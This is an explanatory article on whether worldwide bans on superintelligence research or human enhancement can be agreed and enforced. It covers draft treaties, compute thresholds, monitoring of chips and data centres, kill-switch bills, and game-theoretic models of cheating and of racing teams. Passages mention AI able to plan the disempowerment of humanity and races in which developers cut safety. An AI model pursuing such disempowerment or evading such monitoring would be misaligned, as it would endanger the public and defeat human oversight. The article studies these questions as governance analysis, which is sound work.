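# Whether collective bans on superintelligence or human enhancement research can be agreed and enforced

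## What would be banned, and what a working ban means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Human enhancement means changing the body or brain to raise abilities beyond what health requires. Some people want worldwide bans on research towards superintelligence or on human enhancement research. A standard objection is that such bans cannot work, because profit, curiosity, ideology and rivalry will always push someone to carry on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a general version of this worry. It claims that humanity will obtain all important capabilities unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

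As of December 2026, a ban on superintelligence is still only a proposal. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and Britain, but neither country has passed one. About 70 countries already forbid starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, according to *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, a Lithuanian news report from Diena.lt. Laboratory research on such embryos, however, continues legally in many places.

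### Superintelligence and the work that leads to it

People who want a ban do not all define superintelligence the same way, and the differences would matter in court. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for a halt, defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Two American lawmakers, Sanders and Casar, use a broader definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September 2026, covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When they unveiled the bill later that month, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils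 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the test as exceeding human ability and did not mention matching it. The summary's wording would ban a system that is only as good as people, while the wording Cappelletti reported might allow it. Even a test of exceeding human ability would be hard for a regulator to apply, since computers have beaten people at some specialised tasks for decades. Someone would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities becomes too much, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out.

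Recent American usage has made the term "superintelligence" more confusing. President Trump now calls the United States the "world leader in superintelligence", and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for what most people call AI. Nobody is proposing to ban superintelligence in that loose sense.

A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Researchers call the amount of calculation this takes "compute" and measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by finding a better training method.

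The obvious rule is therefore a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a ban or a duty applies. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that) and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train the system without approval or monitoring. A single advance can also cut the compute needed sharply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. So the MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods as well as large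 training runs.

Scher and colleagues want the restriction on research to be narrow, with room for things like self-driving cars, though they admit it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a web companion to the 2025 book that made the case for a halt, argues that preventing superintelligence for decades would mean roughly the same thing as stopping AI research and development entirely, because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. For anyone who works on general-purpose models, this second description is probably more accurate. The drafters also want to stop well short of superintelligence, before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research.

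### Three kinds of enhancement

Heritable genome editing means editing an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to the resulting child and its descendants. Ordinary gene therapy instead alters cells in a patient's body, such as blood stem cells. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that the patient's children do not inherit the change.

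Research on embryo editing is clearly separate from its use, because scientists can edit an embryo in a dish and study it, usually for no more than fourteen days, without anyone becoming pregnant. In 2026 a team at Cambridge used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, to switch off a gene called NANOG and learn how the cells that later form the body arise (Infobae, *Bebés modificados antes de nacer*, 2026). A group at Columbia University edited genes connected with cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin, which is closer to something a parent might want, but the team itself said that clinical use "remains premature" (Hurt, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, 2026).

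In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), tests a few cells from each and transfers the embryo with the preferred result, without editing any of them. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) reports that most of the countries that answered a 2018 survey allowed such testing to prevent diseases caused by a single gene. A newer practice ranks embryos by genetic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to predict the risk of a disease or a trait such as height. Ranking embryos this way is use rather than research. The science behind the scores comes mostly from studies of living people, so a ban on embryo research would barely affect it.

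Performance drugs also count as enhancement because of how people use them. Athletes take anabolic steroids and students take stimulants, but drug companies developed most of these substances as medicines, so a government could hardly stop the research without also stopping the development of medicines.

The phrase "a ban on enhancement research" is slightly misleading, because only heritable editing, of the three examples, has a research stage that a law could single out, and existing laws mostly target the pregnancy. Lawmakers can also draw the line by method or by purpose. A law against all heritable editing applies whether an edit cures or improves, whereas Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Panama prohibit even non-heritable editing when its purpose appears to be enhancement. Supporters of an AI ban want to step in much earlier. An edited embryo can be kept in the lab, but a trained model may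 already be able to harm anyone within its reach, so Scher and colleagues argue that the halt has to come before training.

### Bans, moratoriums, pauses and rules

A ban is a prohibition with no set end, while a moratorium is meant to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met. Public debate often confuses the two. The best-known call for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, describes a moratorium, because it asks governments not to lift the prohibition before there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The MIRI treaty is also a moratorium, since its drafters would lift it after, among other things, years of demonstrated success in making AI systems do what people intend. Sanders and Casar ask for both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until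 a new federal agency has written safety rules. An earlier Senate bill by Sanders, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

In a voluntary pause, a company or a group of scientists chooses to stop and can choose to start again. The 2023 open letter, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes in a draft bill, asked laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. In autumn 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

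Regulation allows the activity but sets rules for it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so. Britain regulates embryo testing by listing more than 600 conditions for which clinics may test. Some proposals fall between a ban and regulation. OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how far AI may surpass people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and the company left open who would enforce them.

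Who makes the ban also matters. A national law binds everyone in one country, and police and courts can enforce it. A treaty binds states, which have no police force above them, and each state needs its own laws to carry the treaty out. States can also usually withdraw. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the MIRI draft allows withdrawal after twelve months' notice. But a national law doesn't apply abroad. The National Academies expected people who want edited children to travel to wherever a clinic offers the procedure, and an AI company in a country without a ban would keep training.

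### Reaching a ban and enforcing it

The claim that bans don't work can mean that they can't be agreed or that they can't be enforced. A ban is agreed when the parties whose participation is needed accept it, where a party is any state, company or laboratory that the ban binds. It is enforced when breaches are rare and other parties find and stop those that occur. A ban can meet one of these conditions without the other. Scher and colleagues, for example, believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but say that the political will to adopt it does not exist. Whether governments would sign and whether inspectors could catch cheating are therefore largely separate questions that need different evidence.

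Which countries need to take part depends on what the ban is for. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted alone, it might take around six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. A deal between the United States and China that didn't bind other countries might last a couple of years. On their view, those two governments have to agree first and nearly all the others have to follow. But a country that wants to stop its own clinics from producing gene-edited babies can start by itself, and its law does some good even if its neighbours do nothing.

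The two bans also need different standards of enforcement. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos whose DNA he said he had edited, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. A ban on edited children can survive a violation that is punished only afterwards and still deter others. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, a ban on it could not survive even one completed project, so the other parties would have to find the breach and stop it while the work was still going on. Stopping it may be harder than finding it. If a state broke the rules openly, no inspector would be needed to find the breach, but the other parties would still have to decide what they were prepared to do about it.

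A ban's chance of success depends heavily on how long it has to last. Suppose a ban has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in any given year. The chance that it lasts *n* years is 0.99^*n*, which is about 74 percent over 30 years and about 5 percent over 300. With a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse, even the 30-year figure drops to about 21 percent. Real risks will not stay constant, but the calculation shows why someone can accept that every ban fails eventually and still think one worth having. The MIRI drafters want time, potentially decades, to solve a technical problem. They think five years might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough. A permanent ban like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill has no such end point. Similarly, opponents of heritable editing who object that it is unsafe need a ban only until it is safe, while those who object to designing children at all need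 a permanent one.

### Conditions for restraint

Seven conditions affect whether a ban can be reached or enforced: shared belief in the harm, a definable target, few and visible actors, detection, credible penalties, compensation for what parties give up, and durability. A ban probably doesn't need all of them at full strength, and one can partly make up for another.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a government needs little policing if it is convinced that a secret project would kill its own citizens, and that cheating is most likely where leaders see superintelligence as a strategic asset. But belief in a danger can fade. Part of the case against editing embryos was that the older technique damaged chromosomes. Base editing appears to do less of that, although some embryos still end up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells.

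If a ban targets a definite event, such as transferring an edited embryo to a womb, everyone can tell what counts as a breach. No such event marks the creation of superintelligence, so treaty drafters use compute thresholds as a proxy.

For AI, the argument that the actors are few and visible rests on hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. Treaty drafters measure smaller stocks in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, and the MIRI draft would monitor any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. People are harder to count. If Anyone Builds It estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people can improve AI training methods, while Scher and colleagues allow for tens of thousands. Fertility medicine is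 far more spread out, with clinics in an estimated 132 countries at the time of the 2018 survey.

How easily violations can be detected depends partly on what is banned. A data centre that draws as much power as a small city is hard to hide from satellites. A new training method can exist in a few people's heads, so Scher and colleagues propose using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find forbidden research.

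Penalties deter cheating only if potential cheaters expect to suffer them. Sanders and Casar propose to imprison individuals for up to 20 years and dissolve offending companies. Fertility regulators mostly use fines, loss of licence and the threat of prosecution. Options against a state range from sanctions to military strikes on facilities, which the MIRI draft includes as a last resort. It is unclear whether anyone would order a strike on a nuclear power.

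Compensation gives parties a reason to stay in a ban. The MIRI drafters suggest security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *If Anyone Builds It* raises the possibility of paying researchers to work on something else, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Many couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease already have an alternative to gene editing, since a clinic can test their embryos and choose an unaffected one.

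A durable ban outlasts changes of government and technology. If training methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and monitoring data centres would no longer help. Rules on embryos can change for less technical reasons. South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. The council is now consulting the public on whether to allow the practice.

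## The argument that incentives defeat any ban, and the replies

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and that no law could stop them. He argued that advances in automation bring so much economic and military advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected the work to go on even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

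With small changes the same argument applies to human enhancement. It runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence and powerful enhancements are possible, and whoever obtains them expects to gain a lot.
2. Because of that expected gain, at least one party able to develop them will refuse to join a ban, or will join and cheat.
3. One such party is enough to defeat the ban.
4. So no ban can work, and the parties that obey it only hand the lead to someone else.

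Most of the disagreement is about whether some capable party will always refuse to join a ban or cheat on it. The claim that one such party is enough to defeat a ban is much weaker for gene-edited children than for superintelligence.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* for "relinquishment", by which he meant that the world should give up research on self-replicating technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared most of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. Kurzweil thought that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, and that nobody could cut out nanotechnology by itself, because it comes from many separate projects and a trend towards smaller parts in every industry. If governments tried,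 he expected the work to move underground, leaving only terrorists and other reckless people with the expertise. The transhumanist Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic".

But Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He said that he and Joy disagreed about how broad the restrictions should be. On this view, a ban on pregnancies with edited embryos looks fairly practical, since it forbids one act and leaves most of genetics alone. A ban on most general-purpose AI research is much closer to what Kurzweil thought impossible.

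The bioethicists Jason Robert and Françoise Baylis reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The inevitability of genetic enhancement technologies* (2004). They found some of the ethical objections to genetic enhancement persuasive but thought they wouldn't stop it, because of a worldview in which humans are the masters of their own evolutionary future. This explanation is cultural, so it implies that enhancement is inevitable only while people hold that worldview.

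Baylis seems to have changed her view since then. According to the Dutch bookseller Donner, the central message of her book *Altered Inheritance* is that heritable editing "shouldn't be treated as inevitable" and that the decision should be collective. In a 2019 Carnegie Council interview about the book, *Gene Editing, Slow Science, & Public Empowerment, with Françoise Baylis*, she explained what "slow science" and "broad societal consensus" would mean for gene editing.

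### Profit and curiosity

Revenue and spending figures give a rough measure of the profit motive in AI. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), cited unnamed sources. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), cited one source for a figure as of the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and scale up recent sales to a full year, so they don't show what either company actually earned in twelve months. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported an increase of 77 percent on the year before. That total is a spending plan, which can't be audited, and some of the money would go on things other than AI.

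A ban on superintelligence wouldn't wipe out all of this, because customers are paying for models that already exist, but it would threaten the growth that investors hope for. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was looking for new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That is twenty times the unaudited revenue figure, so investors at that price would be paying mostly for expected growth.

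Companies with that much at stake will lobby against a ban, and governments that depend on them for growth may listen. Profit is probably a weaker motive for breaking a ban than for opposing one. A company that secretly trained a forbidden system would have trouble selling it, because advertising it would reveal the violation. The company could use the system privately for research or trading, but its investors and staff would be taking part in a crime. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that reviews past attempts to restrain technology, Anders Sandberg observes that businesses often avoid possible lawsuits and uncertain regulation.

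Most sellers of enhancement are clinics, which don't need to hide if patients will travel to them. A government that hosted such clinics would have a reason not to sign a treaty. Future demand could be much larger than demand for fertility treatment. An essay defending enhancement in The New Atlantis (2011), an American journal, calls treatments to slow ageing the field's "killer app" because nearly everyone can see their appeal.

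Curiosity can motivate scientists even when there is no market for their work. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", where participants argued about how far the largest computers fell short of the human brain. A pessimistic minority put the gap at a factor of ten billion. People who found the problem interesting at that distance are unlikely to lose interest now. Under a ban, such a researcher might test a forbidden training method on a few chips at home, or publish one because it is elegant. The Cambridge team that edited embryos also wanted knowledge rather than a product. A treaty that forbade such experiments would meet resistance from biologists with no interest in enhancement, although their findings may later help someone who is pursuing it.

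Still, curiosity is probably the easiest motive to restrain. Sandberg points out that researchers usually work in the open, for organisations that try to obey the law, and depend on the rest of society for money and prestige. A ban takes away most of that money and prestige. It has less effect on hackers and others who work privately, but private work matters less while training a leading model takes so many chips.

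### Ideology and rivalry between states

Some people believe that stopping would be wrong. Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that the world was cancelling the research that might save them. The online magazine Persuasion published a similar argument in reply to Andrea Miotti, who had called there for a treaty to ban superintelligence. The writer thinks advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for instance by helping to develop vaccines or prevent an asteroid strike, and that hampering it could deprive people of tools they need. A government that agreed would refuse to sign a ban. An engineer who agreed might carry on in secret, and would be harder to deter than a company only weighing a fine against a profit.

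Enhancement has its own movement, transhumanism, which Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, describes as loosely defined and interested in using technology to extend healthy life, eradicate disease and augment human abilities. Others object to the state having any say. The essay in The New Atlantis holds that individuals pursue virtue, and calls it incoherent for the state to aim at collective virtue. Sandberg mentions Elizabeth Parrish, who undertook gene therapy for enhancement without state oversight. Whatever her reasons, her case suggests that a determined person needs little equipment to act on such convictions, at least for changes that affect only that person.

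Rivalry can stop a government from signing a ban even when it would like the work to end. If officials in Washington think a Chinese laboratory would continue in secret, they may prefer to keep going, and officials in Beijing may reason the same way. The MIRI drafters' estimate of a six-month American lead makes this worse, since neither government would have long to discover that the other was cheating. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, add that a race tempts developers to spend less on safety research and to refuse to delay their work to test methods of control. Vinge similarly worried that a machine with strict safety rules built in would be less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

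The enhancement case is more hypothetical. A government that wanted better scientists or soldiers could pay for parents to select embryos with high genetic scores for intelligence, and its neighbours might then fear falling behind. Once some parents were openly breaking a ban, others would have more reason to break it too, because their children would have to compete with enhanced children for school places and jobs. A ban could break down this way even if few people initially wanted enhancement for its own sake.

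### What the completion conjecture leaves open

Under Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, people eventually obtain every important capability, which might seem to settle whether a ban can last. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a looser version that covers every technological capability the laws of physics allow, which is hard to believe. Sandberg explains that a civilisation has limited time and resources, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He takes the conjecture to be about whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that somebody in it wanted.

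The conjecture also applies only if effort doesn't cease, and a successful worldwide ban would end that effort. Anyone who uses the conjecture against a ban therefore has to show separately that people can't stop, which is the point in dispute.

This reply is a bit too quick, because the condition concerns scientific and technological effort in general. Chip designers, neuroscientists and mathematicians would keep working under a ban on AI research, and if the conjecture is true, their discoveries would probably enable someone to build superintelligence eventually. To be certain that the conjecture didn't apply, the world would have to give up science altogether, which hardly anyone who supports a ban wants.

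The conjecture doesn't include a date. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg notes that Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts precisely enough. Nobody had banned the machine, so the example shows only that a feasible invention can go unbuilt for more than a century and a half. A delay that long would be consistent with the conjecture and would give the MIRI drafters far more than the decades they ask for, but it wouldn't satisfy people who want superintelligence never to exist.

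Delay can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg thinks that if people had discovered vaccines before they began long sea voyages, the huge epidemics in the Americas would have been prevented. Delaying superintelligence would help in the same way if researchers used the time to learn how to control such a system. Sandberg would rather put the effort into speeding up protective technologies. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective, and if the conjecture is even roughly right, he expects that someone will eventually develop any deadly technology that is cheap and easy to hide.

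### Whether belief in the danger changes the incentives

All four motives depend partly on what people expect to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the MIRI researchers behind the book and website *If Anyone Builds It*, use this point to argue that governments convinced of the danger would need little policing. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that people who predict cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. They concede that some state might take that bet, but they think the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would want to join a treaty and help enforce it.

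Vinge's claim that the work would continue even if governments were in "deadly fear" of superintelligence looks weak. Governments that fear each other have a reason to hurry, but being first is worth nothing if they all fear the machine. Vinge can be right only if someone with the means to build it still expects to benefit.

Such people may well exist. The writer in Persuasion denies that machines will form their own goals or improve themselves without limit, and many officials might find that more convincing than the argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction. A leader can also believe that the danger is real but that his own engineers are more careful than the other side's. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a coalition of major powers could make a sceptical leader back down by treating any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. This would require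 several nuclear powers to be convinced at the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to North Korea, which they say has not used its nuclear weapons because nobody wins a nuclear war. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because North Korea did build the weapons, in defiance of international law, and superintelligence is dangerous as soon as someone builds it.

Some people might also accept the risk knowingly. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might let people live without biological ageing, so those who care strongly about their own survival may want it to arrive while they are alive. Suppose someone has twenty years left and expects a thousand more if all goes well. If they cared only about their average years of life, they would accept a risk of death of up to 98 percent. Few people think quite like this, and those who care much less about distant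 years might prefer to wait until they are close to death. But an ageing ruler or billionaire could believe most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and still want to go ahead.

Beliefs about whether a ban is possible matter, as well as beliefs about danger. Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky (2020) complain in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* that scientists and others who call heritable editing inevitable have concentrated on a detailed roadmap for it. If enough people assume that something will happen, they stop asking whether it should, which makes it more likely to happen. The same could happen with AI, because a laboratory that is sure its rivals will never stop has little reason to offer to stop.

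### Grace and Maas on restraint

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, wrote one of the best-known replies to the whole argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down without properly examining the idea. Her essay lists technologies that people have held back despite their apparent economic value, including nuclear power, geoengineering, much medical research, and the genetic modification of humans, which countries have barely pursued although it might make them more competitive. Grace also questions whether AI is really an arms race in which each side does best by racing. If building the technology first is likely to kill whoever does it, even a selfish party has reason to stay out, whatever the market would pay.

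Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, has studied technological restraint more generally, including in *Paths Untaken* (2022). People who judge from famous inventions will overestimate how often incentives overcome restraint, because a project that a government quietly dropped may be recorded only in an archive.

The best answer to Grace and Maas is that restraint may be common mainly where the motives to proceed are weak. Sandberg thinks the restrictions on human reproductive cloning succeeded simply because very few people want it. In his view, bans tend to work when few people want the technology, when it needs large and visible facilities, or when one authority makes the decision, and they tend to fail when none of these conditions holds. AI is a mixed case because the incentives are enormous and several governments would have to agree, but training a leading model needs facilities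 that are hard to hide, at least for now.

Some of Grace's examples are technologies in strong demand. Governments have slowed down nuclear power and new medicines even though both are worth a lot of money. But a ban on superintelligence has to stop it everywhere, not just slow it down. Her essay is therefore better evidence that the world could gain time than that it could keep a permanent prohibition.

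### How the incentives differ between the two fields

AI companies can start charging for a new model as soon as they release it. The rewards go to a few companies, their investors and the governments that host them. By contrast, an enhanced embryo takes around twenty years to become an adult who can do research or serve in an army. A president who paid for an enhancement programme would normally have left office before the first children finished primary school, and rival states would have had that time to notice and copy the programme. Performance drugs are an exception among enhancements because they work within days or weeks, which may be why competition pushes athletes towards them so quickly.

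Coming first may also matter far more in AI. Bostrom and colleagues think early versions of superintelligence might quickly build more advanced ones, and they consider the possibility of one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. If governments expect that, they will see second place as close to worthless, and each will find it very hard to wait. The expectation alone is enough to start a race, even though nobody has shown that the first superintelligence would bring such an advantage.

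Early adopters of genetic enhancement could fall behind those who adopt it later. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) supposes that enhancement technology improves about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best available version looks clumsy after five years and badly out of date after ten. Someone who uses a drug or a powered exoskeleton can switch to a better one, but someone whose parents chose or edited them as an embryo would be stuck with the technology of the year they were conceived.

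Each group of children would then grow up to find younger people overtaking them. Sparrow estimates that people are now at the peak of their powers, relative to others, for perhaps twenty to thirty years. In the future he imagines, that peak lasts only two or three years, in their early twenties. They would have to work furiously during it and then spend the rest of their lives falling behind. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and argues that free enhancement for everyone wouldn't prevent it, because the state would have to update the whole population every few years, and many enhancements couldn't be updated at all.

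Sparrow concludes that it may be rational to want some enhancements prohibited altogether, namely those whose positional disadvantages outweigh their absolute advantages. An advantage is positional if it depends on being ahead of other people, as with a place at a selective university, and absolute if it is worth having whatever others have, as with resistance to a disease. Sparrow acknowledges that the argument depends on fast progress. If major improvements came decades apart, people might accept being overtaken late in life, much as they do now. In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, a reply to Sparrow, Savulescu says that with regulation, enhancement can promote justice and correct natural inequality. That seems a better answer to inequality between rich and poor than to inequality between people born five years apart.

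Sparrow gives even people who like the idea of enhancement a reason to agree to a ban, but less reason to obey it. A couple having a child this year can't choose the technology of ten years from now, and if other parents are cheating, their child may be the only one in the class without an enhancement. Couples who can wait do have some reason to, because they can expect better enhancements later, but nobody has a similar reason to let a rival build superintelligence first.

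Someone can support one of these bans without supporting the other. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop work towards superintelligence, but they have spoken in favour of enhancing human intelligence, hoping that more capable researchers could work out how to build such a system safely. Vinge counted biological improvement of the intellect among the routes to superhuman intelligence, and thought that building on the human mind, especially by linking people more closely with computers, would probably be easier than making a superhuman machine from scratch. If he was right, a successful ban on AI could make enhancement more attractive to the states and companies that had given up AI, which would make a ban on enhancement harder to keep.

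## What formal models say about agreeing and cheating

A government deciding whether to keep to a ban has to guess what other governments will do. Game theorists study such decisions by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff, and working out what a player seeking the highest payoff would choose. For superintelligence, they have to invent the payoffs because nobody can measure what a country would gain from it or how bad a disaster would be. The models are still useful for seeing which beliefs lead to a race and which lead to restraint.

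People who expect a ban to collapse usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game each party gains by cheating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all complied, so inspectors and penalties are needed to make them comply. In an assurance game, each party prefers to comply if it trusts the others to do the same, so it mostly needs evidence that they are complying.

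### The gain from cheating

Suppose two countries have agreed to a ban, and one of them considers building superintelligence in secret while the other complies. If the system turns out safe, the cheat gains *B* = 10. If it doesn't, the cheat loses *L* = 100. With a probability *q* of disaster, its net gain on average is

*G* = (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* = 10 − 110*q*

The expected gain from cheating is positive only when the government's estimate of the risk, *q*, is below about 9 percent. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent expects to gain 4.5, while one that puts it above the threshold has no reason to cheat, even if it could never be caught.

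Suppose inspectors have a chance *p* of catching a cheating country before it finishes, and the other country then imposes a penalty *F*. Cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pF*. With a 5 percent risk and a penalty of 9, any detection chance above one third deters cheating. If the government believed the risk was only 1 percent, the detection chance would need to be about one half, and if it believed the risk was 8 percent, about 12 percent would be enough. Convincing a government of the danger therefore reduces how much inspection a treaty needs.

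The 9 percent figure depends on a disaster being ten times as bad as success is good. A leader who thinks it only twice as bad would expect to gain from cheating at any risk below a third, while one who thinks it a hundred times as bad would expect to gain only if the risk were below about 1 percent. Two governments that agree on the risk could therefore still make different choices.

### When a party expects others to cheat

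A government may instead believe that the other country is already building superintelligence. Complying no longer protects it from a disaster, because the other country's system could kill its citizens too. Suppose that losing the race to a safe system costs a country 10, that two racing countries are equally likely to finish first, and that the risk of disaster is the same whether one country builds or both do. One country's payoffs are then:

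| What the two countries do | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0 | 0 |
| It cheats, the other complies | +4.5 | −12 |
| Both cheat | −5 | −20 |
| It complies, the other cheats | −14.5 | −28 |

At a 5 percent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up at −5 when they could have had 0 if both had complied. At 20 percent, it is an assurance game, because each country does better by complying if the other complies and cheating if the other cheats. A working ban and a race are then both stable.

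Which of them happens depends on trust. At a 20 percent risk, a country should comply if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to be complying. At a 10 percent risk, it would need to be more than 90 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, and that verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect. Inspections could create some initial trust, which would grow as states saw each other comply. This is right if leaders think the risk is high, but many of them may not. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of doom.

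Expecting others to cheat also makes deterrence harder. At a 5 percent risk, a country gains 9.5 by joining a race, compared with 4.5 by cheating on a partner that complies. With the same penalty of 9, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from one third to just over one half. The penalty is also less believable, because the country that would impose it is breaking the same treaty.

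Two countries hurrying to beat each other would probably take more risks than one racing alone, and the table leaves out this added danger. If joining the race raised the risk of disaster from 20 percent to more than 28 percent, a country would do better to stay out even if it were certain that the other was cheating.

The payoffs for enhancement are different because the medical risk falls mainly on the cheat's own child. Suppose the money and risk involved in an enhancement count as a loss of 3 for a family, and being ahead of other children who don't have it counts as a gain of 5. Parents who cheat alone gain 2 overall. If everyone cheats, no child is ahead and every family loses 3, but a family that obeys the ban while the others cheat loses 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but only for enhancements whose value is mainly positional, in Sparrow's sense.

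### Racing to the Precipice

If states can't agree on a ban, or a ban collapses, the danger depends on how careful the racers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

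A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The letter *e* stands for enmity. When it equals 1, a team considers a rival's success just as bad as a disaster. These are the chances of disaster that the model's formulas give when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
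| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, but its AI creates the extra risk only if it wins. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about that risk.

More information also increases the danger. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know how it compares with the others can't adjust its precautions this way. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

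Extra teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. With enmity at 0.5 and μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) at 6, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. Only weak teams cut safety under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

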